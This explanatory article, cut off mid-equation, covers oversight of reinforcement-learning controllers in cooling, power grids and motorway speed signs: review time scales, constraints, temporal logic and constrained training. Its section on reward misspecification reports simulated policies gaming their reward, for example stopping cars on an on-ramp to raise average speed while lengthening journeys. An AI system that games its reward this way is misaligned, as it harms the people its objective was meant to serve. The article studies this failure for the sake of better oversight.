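# Overseeing learned controllers in power grids, cooling, traffic and industry

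## Learned controllers and why they cannot be questioned

A learned controller is software that runs physical equipment by a rule that an algorithm fitted to data or simulation. A conventional controller uses a rule that an engineer wrote. Both take in sensor readings and put out commands, and they can look identical from the control room. In either case a temperature target moves, a pump starts, or a speed limit sign drops from 70 to 60. When somebody asks why a conventional controller issued a command, they can look up the line of logic behind it and perhaps talk to the engineer who wrote it. A learned controller usually has no such line to look up, because its rule is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers.

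Operators have used learned controllers to control cooling at Google's data centres and at two commercial sites where DeepMind worked with the building-systems company Trane. They have also used them to control speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 near Nashville and combustion in four Chinese coal-fired power plants.

### The loops in a cooling plant

Many large buildings use water to carry heat away. Pumps push chilled water through coils, where it absorbs heat from the indoor air passing over them. A refrigeration machine called a chiller then moves the heat into a second circuit, the condenser water, which flows to cooling towers outside and loses the heat by evaporation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two plants of this kind, one on a university campus and one in a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

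A control loop repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap. Each chiller contains one. Its target, or setpoint, might be 44 °F for the water leaving the machine; if the sensor reads 46, the chiller works harder until the reading comes down. Learned controllers did not replace these equipment-level loops.

The learned part is a supervisory controller one level above the equipment's own control loops. It chooses the setpoints and leaves the equipment to reach them. At one of the two sites, its output was a list of twelve values, including a water temperature between 40 and 52 °F for each of three chillers, a cooling-tower temperature, a condenser-water flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute, and the number of pumps and towers to run. The plant's response shows up in the next set of readings, so the supervisory controller is also part of a loop, though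 a slower one. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. One drawback is that a chiller's own loop will bring the water to a bad setpoint as accurately as to a good one.

Choosing the twelve values well is hard because they interact. Colder condenser water uses more power at the towers but saves power at the chillers, and the best temperature depends on the weather, the humidity, the building's load and the number of machines running. Engineers conventionally set the values with hand-written rules, called the Sequence of Operations, which they build from experience and basic physics. The rules that Luo and colleagues compared against kept the condenser water setpoint fixed, while their learned controller varied it and on average set it lower.

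Motorway control has the same history. Most speed-limit systems follow threshold rules, such as posting a lower limit when traffic density passes a set value. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, attribute the popularity of these rules to their simplicity, since they need no training data and little computing power. The rules adapt poorly to situations their designers did not foresee, and they are bad at balancing several aims at once.

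A learned policy adjusts to conditions that resemble its training, but it can fail in others. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives an example from drone racing. A learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track the human champions won easily. In unfamiliar conditions, a learned policy still outputs a number, and that number may look normal.

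### How a controller learns

Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a decision rule by scoring its results. It has few terms, and the cooling plant has an example of each.

The state is the controller's input at a given moment. In the cooling plants, it was 50 measurements that the engineers picked from 176 available. (Strictly, these are observations, since no set of sensors captures everything about a building.) The action is the list of setpoints and switching commands. The policy is the function that maps a state to an action. The reward is a single number that scores the result after each step. Here it was the negative of the energy the plant used in the last five minutes, so using less energy scored higher.

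Rewards arrive one step at a time, but a setpoint chosen now affects energy use for a while afterwards. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds up the rewards to come:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step that counts, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, energy used an hour from now counts for about 89 percent as much as energy used now, and energy used at this time tomorrow counts for less than 6 percent as much. The designer decides how far ahead consequences matter by choosing $\gamma$ and $T$. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

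One way to find a good policy is to estimate an action value function, $Q(s,a)$, which gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy after that. Given a good estimate of $Q$, the policy can pick the action with the highest value. The cooling system worked in roughly this way. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, and ten neural networks predicted the energy each would use. The software threw out candidates that it expected to break the plant's limits. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the ten networks disagreed. The cooling system's policy was therefore a search guided by networks, whereas the policy on I-24 is a network that maps its readings directly to one of five speed limits.

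Luo and colleagues dropped discounting. Their networks predicted average power over the next 15 minutes, partly because facility managers find a fixed window easier to understand than a discount factor. That window is too short for some decisions. A chiller should not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so the engineers used hand-written rules instead of the networks to choose how many chillers to run. Working systems often combine learned and hand-written parts in this way, and anyone trying to explain a particular command first has to find out which part produced it.

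The source of a controller's experience matters as much as the formula. In the textbook version, a controller learns by trial and error, which is a poor idea on a plant that people depend on. One alternative is to learn in simulation, as the I-24 policy did. The other is offline learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as learning a policy directly from datasets, such as the operating logs of the real system.

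Logs from a rule-based controller make weak training data because the controller does much the same thing every day. The cooling team had somewhat less than a year of such logs, in which many of the setpoints never changed. Networks trained on them often predicted energy use quite well while ignoring the setpoints completely, because weather and load were enough to predict it. Such a network is useless for choosing setpoints, and its prediction error does not reveal the problem. The team eventually discarded the old logs and trained only on data from periods when the learned controller was running the plant, although there was only about a tenth as much of it.

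### How long a person has to check

A person could in principle make up for the missing explanations by reviewing each command before it takes effect. How realistic this is depends first on how often commands come.

Power converters, the electronics that connect batteries, solar panels and long-distance direct-current lines to the grid, have some of the fastest control loops. *Model-Free Control for Multi-Time Scale Dynamics of Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2026) gives time scales of 2 to 5 milliseconds for their inner loops and 20 to 50 milliseconds for the outer ones. In the laboratory experiment in *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025), a ten-dollar microcontroller ran a controller built from recorded data and sent new current setpoints every 10 milliseconds. The control layers are arranged as in the cooling plant but run about thirty thousand times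 as fast.

Grid frequency drifts from its nominal 50 or 60 hertz whenever generation and demand fall out of balance. Primary control, the automatic first response, acts within tenths of a second to a few minutes. According to *Rethinking Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Kërçi, Vaca and colleagues, 2026), the first European reserve must be fully active within 30 seconds, the automatic reserve behind it within 5 minutes, and the reserve that operators activate manually within 12.5 minutes. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) explains in its training slides, *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), that primary controls react faster than operators can and that manual action happens on a scale of minutes.

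| System | Time between decisions, or to respond | What a person can check in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Power converter | 2–50 milliseconds for its own loops; seconds or minutes for slower loops above them | Nothing in the fast loops; checking happens before installation or afterwards from recordings |
| Grid frequency, first response | Fractions of a second to begin; 30 seconds to full effect in Europe | Nothing until the response is under way |
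| Motorway speed signs | 30 seconds | One sign against one camera view, but not a whole corridor |
| Chiller setpoints | 5 minutes | A dozen values against the usual ones, if someone is watching |

Human review of the systems in the lower two rows would be harder than it looks. The 67 controllers on the I-24 corridor each make a decision every 30 seconds, or about 193,000 a day in total. A cooling plant's controller makes only 288 a day, but each decision contains a dozen values, and the software must choose them within a minute of receiving new readings, before the readings go stale. A human reviewer would have to keep to the same schedule, day and night.

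In 2016, Google's data centres began using a system that recommended cooling actions, which operators vetted and carried out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators said this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. By 2018 the system was sending commands directly to the plant, where the local control system checked them, and operators could still switch the AI off. This is a company's account of its own product, but the complaint is believable. Cooling is the slowest system in the table, so if approving each action was too much work there, the practice seems unlikely to last in faster systems.

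*Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) shows that research on learned control covers the full range of speeds in power systems, from frequency regulation to demand management. Field use covers less of this range. Su and colleagues find that operators have so far piloted learned control in low-risk, small-scale systems, and they consider emergency grid control, which needs a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds, still a hard case.

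### What is missing without language, and what is left

A human plant operator who lowers the condenser-water setpoint by four degrees at three in the morning might announce the change and its purpose beforehand, and might write their reasoning in the log. Asked about it later, they could say whether the open valve on the second tower had affected the decision. A controller with no language interface provides only the new setpoint, without stating its intention beforehand, recording its reasoning or answering questions afterwards.

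Being unable to ask a controller for its reasons is a real loss, but one that is easy to exaggerate. People give wrong reasons for what they did, and their stated reasons were only ever leads to check. Adding a language model to explain the controller does not restore what is missing, because its explanations come from a second system and need checking against the first. Some decisions are also partly random, so no reason fully explains them. The cooling system made about one decision in twenty, or some fourteen a day, by a weighted lottery that favoured promising but uncertain actions, in order to gather more varied data.

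Four kinds of evidence remain. The easiest to read is the written specification, which lists the sensor readings the controller receives, the commands it may give, what it should minimise and the limits that apply. The cooling project kept all of this in one configuration file. A manager can read such a file and object to it before or after the controller goes live. But the file records only what the designers asked for, which may differ from what the controller learned to do. The networks that ignored their setpoints had been trained on a sensible objective.

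The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine every command when combined with the sensor readings, the surrounding software and any random draws. But the layer sizes that Luo and colleagues report imply roughly eight million weights across the ten networks, and no engineer can read a policy from them as they would read a rule. Su and colleagues class most reinforcement learning as a black box, with a few interpretable variants, and describe methods built on physical equations as simpler to debug. The team also retrained the cooling networks every day on the newest data, so an investigator needs the weights from the day in question.

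Engineers can observe a controller's behaviour directly by testing a copy of it. They can feed the copy any readings, change one, and see how the output changes, as often as needed and without affecting the plant. Most interviews don't allow such a controlled comparison. But engineers can't test every situation. Even if each of the 50 inputs could only be "high" or "low", there would be about a quadrillion combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 36 years. Engineers therefore have to choose which situations to try, and they will tend to choose ones they have already thought of.

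Physical records, such as temperatures, flows, meter readings and the speeds that drivers actually drove, are also available, whatever the network's internals look like. They show what happened to the equipment as well as what the controller commanded, but not what would have happened under a different command. To work out why their controller ran the condenser water colder than the rules did, Luo and colleagues compared moments with similar weather, load, supply temperature and number of running chillers, and found that lower condenser setpoints went with lower total power. They inferred that the controller was using more power at the towers to save a larger amount at the chillers. This explanation is convincing and the physics supports it, but it came from the engineers rather than the controller, and only a few moments in the record were similar enough to compare.

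## Specifying goals and limits

An experienced plant manager can look at a screen of readings and see that something is wrong. For a learned controller, someone has to express that judgement mathematically in advance. They must turn "keep the tenants comfortable, look after the chillers and use less power" into one quantity to minimise and a list of limits written as inequalities, and the controller will not account for anything they leave out.

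Luo and colleagues set out the problem for their two cooling plants like this:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le a_t\le y \quad\text{and}\quad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c})\le u$$

The goal in the first part is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return $G$, where a high return means low energy use. In the conditions, $a_t$ is the command at step $t$, and $x$ and $y$ are the lowest and highest values it may take. The function $c$ summarises a sensor's readings between now and $T_c$, for instance by taking the highest one, and $u$ is the limit on that summary.

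The condition on $a_t$ is an action constraint, a limit on what the controller may command. In one example from the project, $a_1 \le 42$, where $a_1$ is a chiller's temperature setpoint. Software can enforce this exactly by never sending a setpoint above 42. The condition on $c$ is an observation constraint, a limit on what the sensors may later read, such as a rule that a temperature must stay at or below 45 °F throughout the window. Blocking a fixed set of commands can't enforce this limit, because the reading also depends on conditions in the building. A setpoint that holds the water at 44 °F on a quiet morning may let it reach 46 °F once the lecture halls fill up. The controller therefore has to predict the reading, and its ability to respect the limit depends on how accurate its predictions are. Luo and colleagues accept that chance events such as the weather may make it impossible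 to guarantee that the limit will hold.

Some limits also need much longer predictions than others. A new water flow takes effect within about five minutes, but when a chiller is switched off, the rule against frequent switching may force the remaining machines to carry the load for two hours. The facilities also had rules about sharing running time fairly among the chillers over several weeks. Following those rules would have required predictions weeks ahead, so the team did not let the learned controller choose the order in which chillers start and stop.

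### What the list contained and what it lost

The finished list had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints for a controller that set twelve values at a time. Even a coarse grid of settings gives about ten million combinations of these values, and the action constraints cut them to about a hundred thousand.

Some constraints were single inequalities with a fixed number in them. Others had several layers, like one limit on a temperature $\theta$ that amounts to this:

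$$\theta \le \min(M,\ R+3)$$

Here $M$ is a ceiling and $R$ is a reference value that changes linearly with another quantity over a set range. Outside that range, $R$ stays at the nearer end value. Six numbers determine $M$ and $R$. They include both sensor readings and values that the facility manager sets, and may change over time.

For example, suppose the further quantity is the outdoor temperature, and the reference falls steadily from 48 °F when it is 60 °F outside to 42 °F when it is 90 °F outside. The limit is three degrees above the reference but never exceeds the ceiling, say 50 °F. On a 75 °F day, the reference is 45 °F and the limit is 48 °F. A manager might describe this rule as "run it colder when it's hot out, within reason".

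The facility managers had never had to write their knowledge in this form. According to Luo and colleagues, a manager can easily tell whether a situation breaks a rule but finds it very difficult to list all the rules beforehand. The rules left off the list are probably the largest loss when managers' knowledge is written down. The list covers only the situations somebody thought of, and an optimiser is quite likely to find others.

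The inequalities also don't distinguish a serious limit from a habitual one. Exceeding 45 °F by a tenth of a degree for five minutes breaks the rule just as much as exceeding it by six degrees all afternoon. In practice, the managers would tolerate small violations of the observation constraints. The team tried to assign penalties to these violations but found it very hard to get specific values from anyone.

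### Two trials and a negotiation

The trials at the university and the commercial building each lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based baseline controller alternated daily so that both ran under similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The analysts excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous day's decisions still affected the plant. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

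*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial building. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the equipment runs close to its maximum, which leaves the controller fewer choices. Savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that more training data, software fixes and the arrival of autumn may have contributed, but they could not separate the effects.

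This is a good design for a field experiment, and the baseline was a fair comparison because engineers had tuned it while preparing the sites. Luo and colleagues therefore expect larger savings against an average plant. But neither trial covered a full year, and the economics survey is right to treat them as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout. A later paper, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, 2025), also reports savings, of 14 to 21 percent over 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with no violation of safety or operational constraints.

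A claim of no violations is only as strong as the list of constraints behind it. In the cooling trials, the constraints contradicted one another at some decision steps, so the software discarded every candidate action and control went back to the baseline controller. Such a contradiction could arise between two rules that are each sensible alone, if one requires a minimum flow whenever two chillers run and the other caps the flow below that minimum at low load. The engineers traced the failures to particular groups of constraints and worked with Trane to fix them.

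A limit that is too tight is harder to notice than a contradiction, because it produces no error and the plant just saves less than it could. The team found several such limits by comparing the decisions of the baseline and learned controllers. The baseline had taken actions that the learned controller would also have taken if its rules had allowed them. Trane agreed to relax those limits.

The baseline also violated some of the written observation constraints, at a rate comparable to the learned controller's. Some limits were so tight that both controllers violated them. This is reassuring about the learned controller, but the written constraints evidently did not describe how people had been running the plant. A controller's violation count is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline's count.

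Loosening limits by negotiation was reasonable here but risky, because an optimiser will push as hard against a necessary limit as against a mistaken one. Telling them apart takes an engineer who knows why the limit was set, and that knowledge is easy to lose over months of revising a list of 83 constraints. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a document that records a system's objective and a log of every change. Its hypothetical example is a traffic controller for a freeway exit, whose log includes a longer planning horizon, new oversight measures and complaints from the people affected.

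### Rules about time

Many of a manager's limits involve time. A room may go over 27 °C for a few minutes after a door opens, but not for the whole afternoon. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for such rules. *RTAMT* (2025), which presents software for checking them on running systems, describes STL as an extension of an older logic for statements about the order of events. STL adds measured quantities and real time.

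An STL rule starts from an inequality, such as "the temperature is at most 27", and adds operators that specify when it must hold. The operator $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$, read as "always", requires the inequality to hold at every moment between $a$ and $b$ time units from now. The operator $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$, read as "eventually", requires it to hold at some moment in that interval.

A rule also has a margin of satisfaction, usually called its robustness, which measures how comfortably the rule holds or how badly it fails. *RTAMT* credits Fainekos and Pappas with first proposing margins of this kind. For "at most 27", the margin of one reading is 27 minus the reading. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the usual way to combine the margins of several readings:

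$$\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t') \qquad\quad \rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')$$

Here $\varphi$ is the inequality and $\rho$ the margin. "Always" uses the worst margin over time, and "eventually" uses the best. A positive margin means the rule holds, a negative one means it fails, and zero is inconclusive. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) explains the size of the margin as the amount of disturbance the signal can take before the verdict changes.

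Suppose a sensor reads 25, 26.5, 27.4 and 26 °C at five-minute intervals.

| Minute | Reading (°C) | Margin (27 minus the reading) | Best margin from now to 10 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 27.4 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 15 | 26 | 1 | 1 |

The margin for the rule "always at most 27" is the smallest number in the third column, −0.4, so this quarter-hour record fails the rule by 0.4 degrees. The margin for "back to 27 or below within 10 minutes" is the smallest number in the last column, 1, so the record passes that rule. The last two windows run past the end of the record, but further readings could only raise their best margins. A manager who has only said "27 degrees maximum" may not have decided which rule they meant.

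The cooling project's limit on the highest reading in a window is equivalent to an "always" rule with a margin of 45 minus that reading. STL can also express recovery rules, in a form that a computer can process. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), for example, covers how to diagnose and repair specifications that no controller can meet, which the cooling team did by hand.

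A rule written in precise notation can still be incomplete. One reading of 27.4 °C and six hours at 27.4 °C both give the "always" rule a margin of −0.4, because the minimum ignores duration. The recovery rule has a worse gap, since a temperature that swings between 35 and 26 °C at every reading satisfies it with a margin of 1, the same score as in the table. Few rooms could change temperature that quickly, but the air in a supply duct might.

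### Satisfying the objective and defeating its purpose

The reward in the cooling trials was based only on energy use, so on its own it would favour switching the plant off. The constraints ruled that out. Designers would not overlook such an obvious loophole, but they do miss less obvious ones.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic simulation in which cars join a highway from an on-ramp. A learned policy drives some of the cars, and the others follow a standard model of human driving. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the policy for a high average speed, which seems similar. Small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, so the far more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving. This raised the average speed but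 also the average journey time, because the cars on the ramp stayed stuck there.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured the damage in the same kind of simulation in *Correlated Proxies*. They defined the true reward as the negative of everyone's total commute time. Human-like driving scored about −2,280, while the policy trained on average speed scored about −57,380, some 25 times worse. A policy trained directly on commute time scored −930, so the learning algorithm was capable of solving the intended problem.

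Laidlaw and colleagues explain that designers choose a measure because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic doesn't show whether speed still tracks the goal when somebody does. Optimisation leads a policy into such unusual situations whenever they score highly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the written reward does worse on the true reward than a base policy. For a plant, the baseline controller is the natural comparison, provided that somebody can measure the true goal.

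To fix this, they penalised the learned policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. In the traffic case, the best version scored −1,150, which was better than human-like driving and a little worse than training on the true goal.

Pan and colleagues sort these mistakes into three kinds. A designer can weight the right measures wrongly, measure the wrong thing, such as speed instead of journey time, or measure too small an area. If a city monitors only its highways, for example, the controller may push congestion into side streets. Of the nine flawed rewards they tested, across traffic, epidemic control, blood glucose and a video game, five made the true result worse and four did no visible harm. The harmless ones are hard to pick out in advance. In most of the cases, the written reward and the true one were positively correlated, but the policies still exploited the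 differences between them.

The behaviour can also change suddenly, which is more worrying for an operator. In four of the nine cases, the true result dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Upgrading to a larger network could therefore turn a controller that merges into one that blocks the ramp, even if the specification stayed the same. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted policy. On the ramp problem, their detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one between 53 and 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

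All of this happened in simulation. But unexpected behaviour has persisted with newer methods. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 first-hand accounts of it from across machine learning and conclude that it is still common.

### Weighted rewards or hard limits

The cooling team kept its objective and its limits apart. Another common approach is to put everything into the reward. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) uses a typical formula:

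$$r_t = r_T + \lambda_P\, r_P$$

Here $r_T$ is a penalty for uncomfortable temperatures, $r_P$ is minus the power used, and the weight $\lambda_P$ sets how much power counts relative to comfort. If a designer sets the weight so that one degree of overheating for one step counts as much as using 10 kilowatt-hours, the controller will overheat the building by a degree for a step whenever that saves more than 10 kilowatt-hours.

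There are good reasons to use a weighted reward. Comfort is a matter of degree, and a room at 27.1 °C is barely less comfortable than one at 26.9 °C. A weighted reward also still ranks the available actions when every one of them violates a limit, whereas the cooling controller had to hand back control of the plant when it had no permitted action.

Nobody knows the right weights. Luo and colleagues could not get them from the facility managers, and with 24 observation constraints they would have needed many. Research on traffic signals has the same difficulty. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites a survey in which 30 percent of studies based the reward on queue length, 13 percent on delay and 9 percent on waiting time. Many designers mix several such measures. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) found that different mixtures of queue length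 and waiting time gave very different results, even though both measures are correlated with travel time. It proves that minimising queue length alone is equivalent to minimising travel time, and this simple reward beat the complicated ones in its experiments. Where such a proof is possible, it is much better than tuning weights, but it covers only the goal in the proof, and a queue of cars does not include pedestrians waiting to cross.

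Hard limits are useful because people can read them and no saving justifies an exception. Public authorities already tend to think in terms of such limits. Chen and colleagues argue that cities will not trust learned controllers to run traffic signals without assurance that the controllers follow rules such as a minimum green time.

The speed signs on Interstate 24 show why a weighted reward may not provide that assurance. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on a weighted sum of three terms, which penalised high limits in congested traffic, encouraged a gradual slowdown before a queue, and favoured higher limits when the road was clear. A US manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next in a slowdown, so the signs can read 70, 60, 50 but not 70, 50, 30. The slowdown term encouraged the policy to comply, but it could still break the rule in testing,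 so the engineers removed the illegal options from its choices.

Putting limits in the reward changes what a controller learns, but evidence from cooling also suggests that the equipment still needs a layer that enforces them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first imitated existing control and then corrected the learned controller's actions before they reached the plant. This method led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties in the reward did, and still saved substantial power. Because it combined imitation with correction, the correction step may not account for all of the improvement. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about controllers that command equipment directly.

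Hard limits have drawbacks besides contradictions. The Tennessee authorities required posted speeds to stay close to the actual speed of traffic so that drivers could make sense of the signs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some more exotic ways of dissolving traffic waves. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that someone who can't write a correct reward may not be able to write correct constraints either. That objection is weakest for action constraints. A limit on the difference in posted speed between two neighboring signs is easy to state and enforce exactly, so there is little reason to use a weighted term in the reward instead. The choice between a hard limit and a weighted term is closer for observation constraints, because even a hard limit on observations depends on a prediction.

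Many designs use both. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted cruise controllers that save fuel by smoothing out stop-and-go waves on the same interstate. They saw the loophole in advance: a car can save fuel by stopping, or by leaving an absurd gap in front. Their reward was

$$r_t = -c_1\,\bar{E}_t - c_2\,a_t^2 - c_3\,[\text{gap outside its range}] - c_4\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}$$

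where $\bar{E}_t$ is the average fuel use of the car and the 24 behind it, $a_t$ its acceleration, $h_t$ the gap in front and $v_t$ its speed. The bracket equals 1 when the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise, and the last term applies only above a small minimum gap and speed. Hard rules sit on top. If a collision is six seconds away or less, by a cautious estimate, the car brakes at its maximum rate whatever the policy proposes. If the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is larger, the car accelerates. In simulation, with these controllers in 4 percent of the cars, fuel savings passed 15 percent on stretches with many waves. The gap range in the third term has the same boundaries as the hard rules, so the policy loses reward whenever it relies on them to step in.

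## Training controllers to respect limits

A controller needs no training to respect action constraints, but to respect an observation constraint, it has to learn which commands will push a reading over its limit. It could learn this most directly by exceeding the limit, but few operators would allow that on a working plant. Learning from the records of a well-run plant is safer, but those records contain few violations.

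### Penalties in the reward

The simplest training method is a weighted reward, which penalizes the controller whenever a reading passes its limit. According to Su and colleagues, the controller may ignore the limit if the penalty's weight is too low, and becomes too cautious to try useful actions if it is too high. The controller can also hover at the limit and occasionally cross it.

A controller learns from a penalty, even a well-chosen one, only after incurring it. In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in a data centre simulated with EnergyPlus, a program for modelling buildings. Every 15 minutes, the controller set the temperature and flow of the air supplied to the server hall. It lost reward when the hall strayed too far from a target temperature, and the safety limit was 32 °C. Over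 50 simulated days of training, or 4,800 decisions, it violated the limit more than 1,000 times, sometimes by more than 15 °C even with the target at 21 °C. The trained controller used 20 to 25 percent less power than a conventional one, but a real data centre would have lost its servers long before training ended.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can choose how much violation to allow and let the training procedure find the weight. The mathematical setting for this is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, actions and rewards already described, plus the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost, which the procedure counts separately from the reward. The cost might be 1 for each step on which a room is too hot and 0 otherwise. The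 problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the allowance. The cost can be a discounted total or an average per step. With the 0-or-1 cost, the average is the share of steps over the limit.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to solve this, which folds the constraint back into a single expression:

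$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[\,J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\,\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violation. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price according to how the policy did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the price change, which amounts to

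$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the measured cost of the current policy and $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose the allowance is 0.1 percent of steps and $\eta$ is 100. If a policy exceeds the limit on 1.1 percent of steps, the penalty weight rises by 1. If the next policy exceeds it on only 0.05 percent, the weight falls by 0.05. The weight can't fall by more than 0.1 per round, because the violation rate can't go below zero. With an allowance of zero, the weight could never fall, however cautious the policy became.

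This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide how large the penalty for a violation should be. The facility managers in the cooling trials could not say, but they might have been able to say how many violations they would tolerate. If a plant has several limits, each gets its own multiplier, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes for industrial processes.

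The penalty for breaking a limit can be hard to stabilize, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the penalty reacts too slowly, the policy breaks the limit, and if it reacts too strongly, the policy becomes overcautious, so training can swing between the two. The penalty's update behaves like integral control, a form of feedback that adds up past errors and tends to overshoot. One remedy in the economics survey is to adjust the penalty with a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback controller, which also responds to the current error and how fast it is changing.

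The same survey tests the method on a simulated factory with a carbon budget. Ordinary learning achieved a return of about 258 but exceeded the budget, with emissions of about 99. With a multiplier, the return fell to 178 and emissions to 28, within the budget. The exact solution chooses at random between dirty and clean energy in one state, because a random mixture can use exactly the average emissions allowed. Plant managers may be reluctant to accept a controller that makes this choice at random.

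### What an average allows

A constraint on the average rate of violations does not limit how long any one violation lasts. If a controller may exceed a temperature limit in 0.1 percent of five-minute steps, it may do so in about 105 of the 105,120 steps in a year. Two brief excursions a week, which would hardly matter in most buildings, would satisfy this constraint, but so would a single overheating event lasting 8.8 hours.

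Measuring how many degrees the temperature exceeds the limit, instead of counting the steps above it, is only a limited improvement. An average allowance of 0.001 °C over the limit permits one degree of overheating for 8.8 hours in a year, or 10.5 degrees for 50 minutes. The constraint also applies to an expected value, so good years can offset bad ones. A policy that never overheats in nine years and then overheats for 88 hours in the tenth still averages 0.1 percent of the time over the limit.

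Su and colleagues describe a stricter version, which requires the total cost to stay within a bound with at least a chosen probability. This can rule out the bad tenth year, but it still permits the single long event if the year's total is within the bound. They consider averages reasonable for planning and storage scheduling, where short deviations do little harm, but most limits in power systems have to hold at every instant. Power-system researchers use the multiplier method most, though Su and colleagues say it can't guarantee strict compliance.

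Training may also fail to keep average violations within the allowance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers in simulation with a multiplier and a 1 percent allowance. The best saved version of the pendulum controller broke its hard limits 7.95 percent of the time, and the best controller for a four-rotor drone did so 35.4 percent of the time. The final versions were worse, at about 43 and 59 percent, and the pendulum figure varied greatly between training runs. On a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the best version had almost no violations, but many runs of the final version ended early in failure, and the averaged cost signal did not reflect those failures. The paper proposes a different method, overriding unsafe actions, and uses the multiplier method for comparison, so the multiplier method may have been tuned too little, but the violation rates are too high for tuning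 alone to explain.

### Staying close to the logs

Both penalties and multipliers normally let the controller break limits while it learns. Offline learning avoids this by training only on records of past operation. However, the action value function $Q$ then has to estimate the return of actions that never appear in those records, and some of its estimates will be far too high. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will favor these overestimated actions. Training then uses the inflated values as targets for further estimates, so the errors grow.

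Suppose the fans in a server room have never run below half speed. A network trained on the logs learns that slower fans use less power, but the logs contain no examples of the room heating up as a result. The network may well rate a fan speed of 20 percent as excellent.

A common remedy makes the policy pay for departing from what the logs show. Leaving out one term, the objective that Zhan and colleagues used is

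$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\,\big]$$

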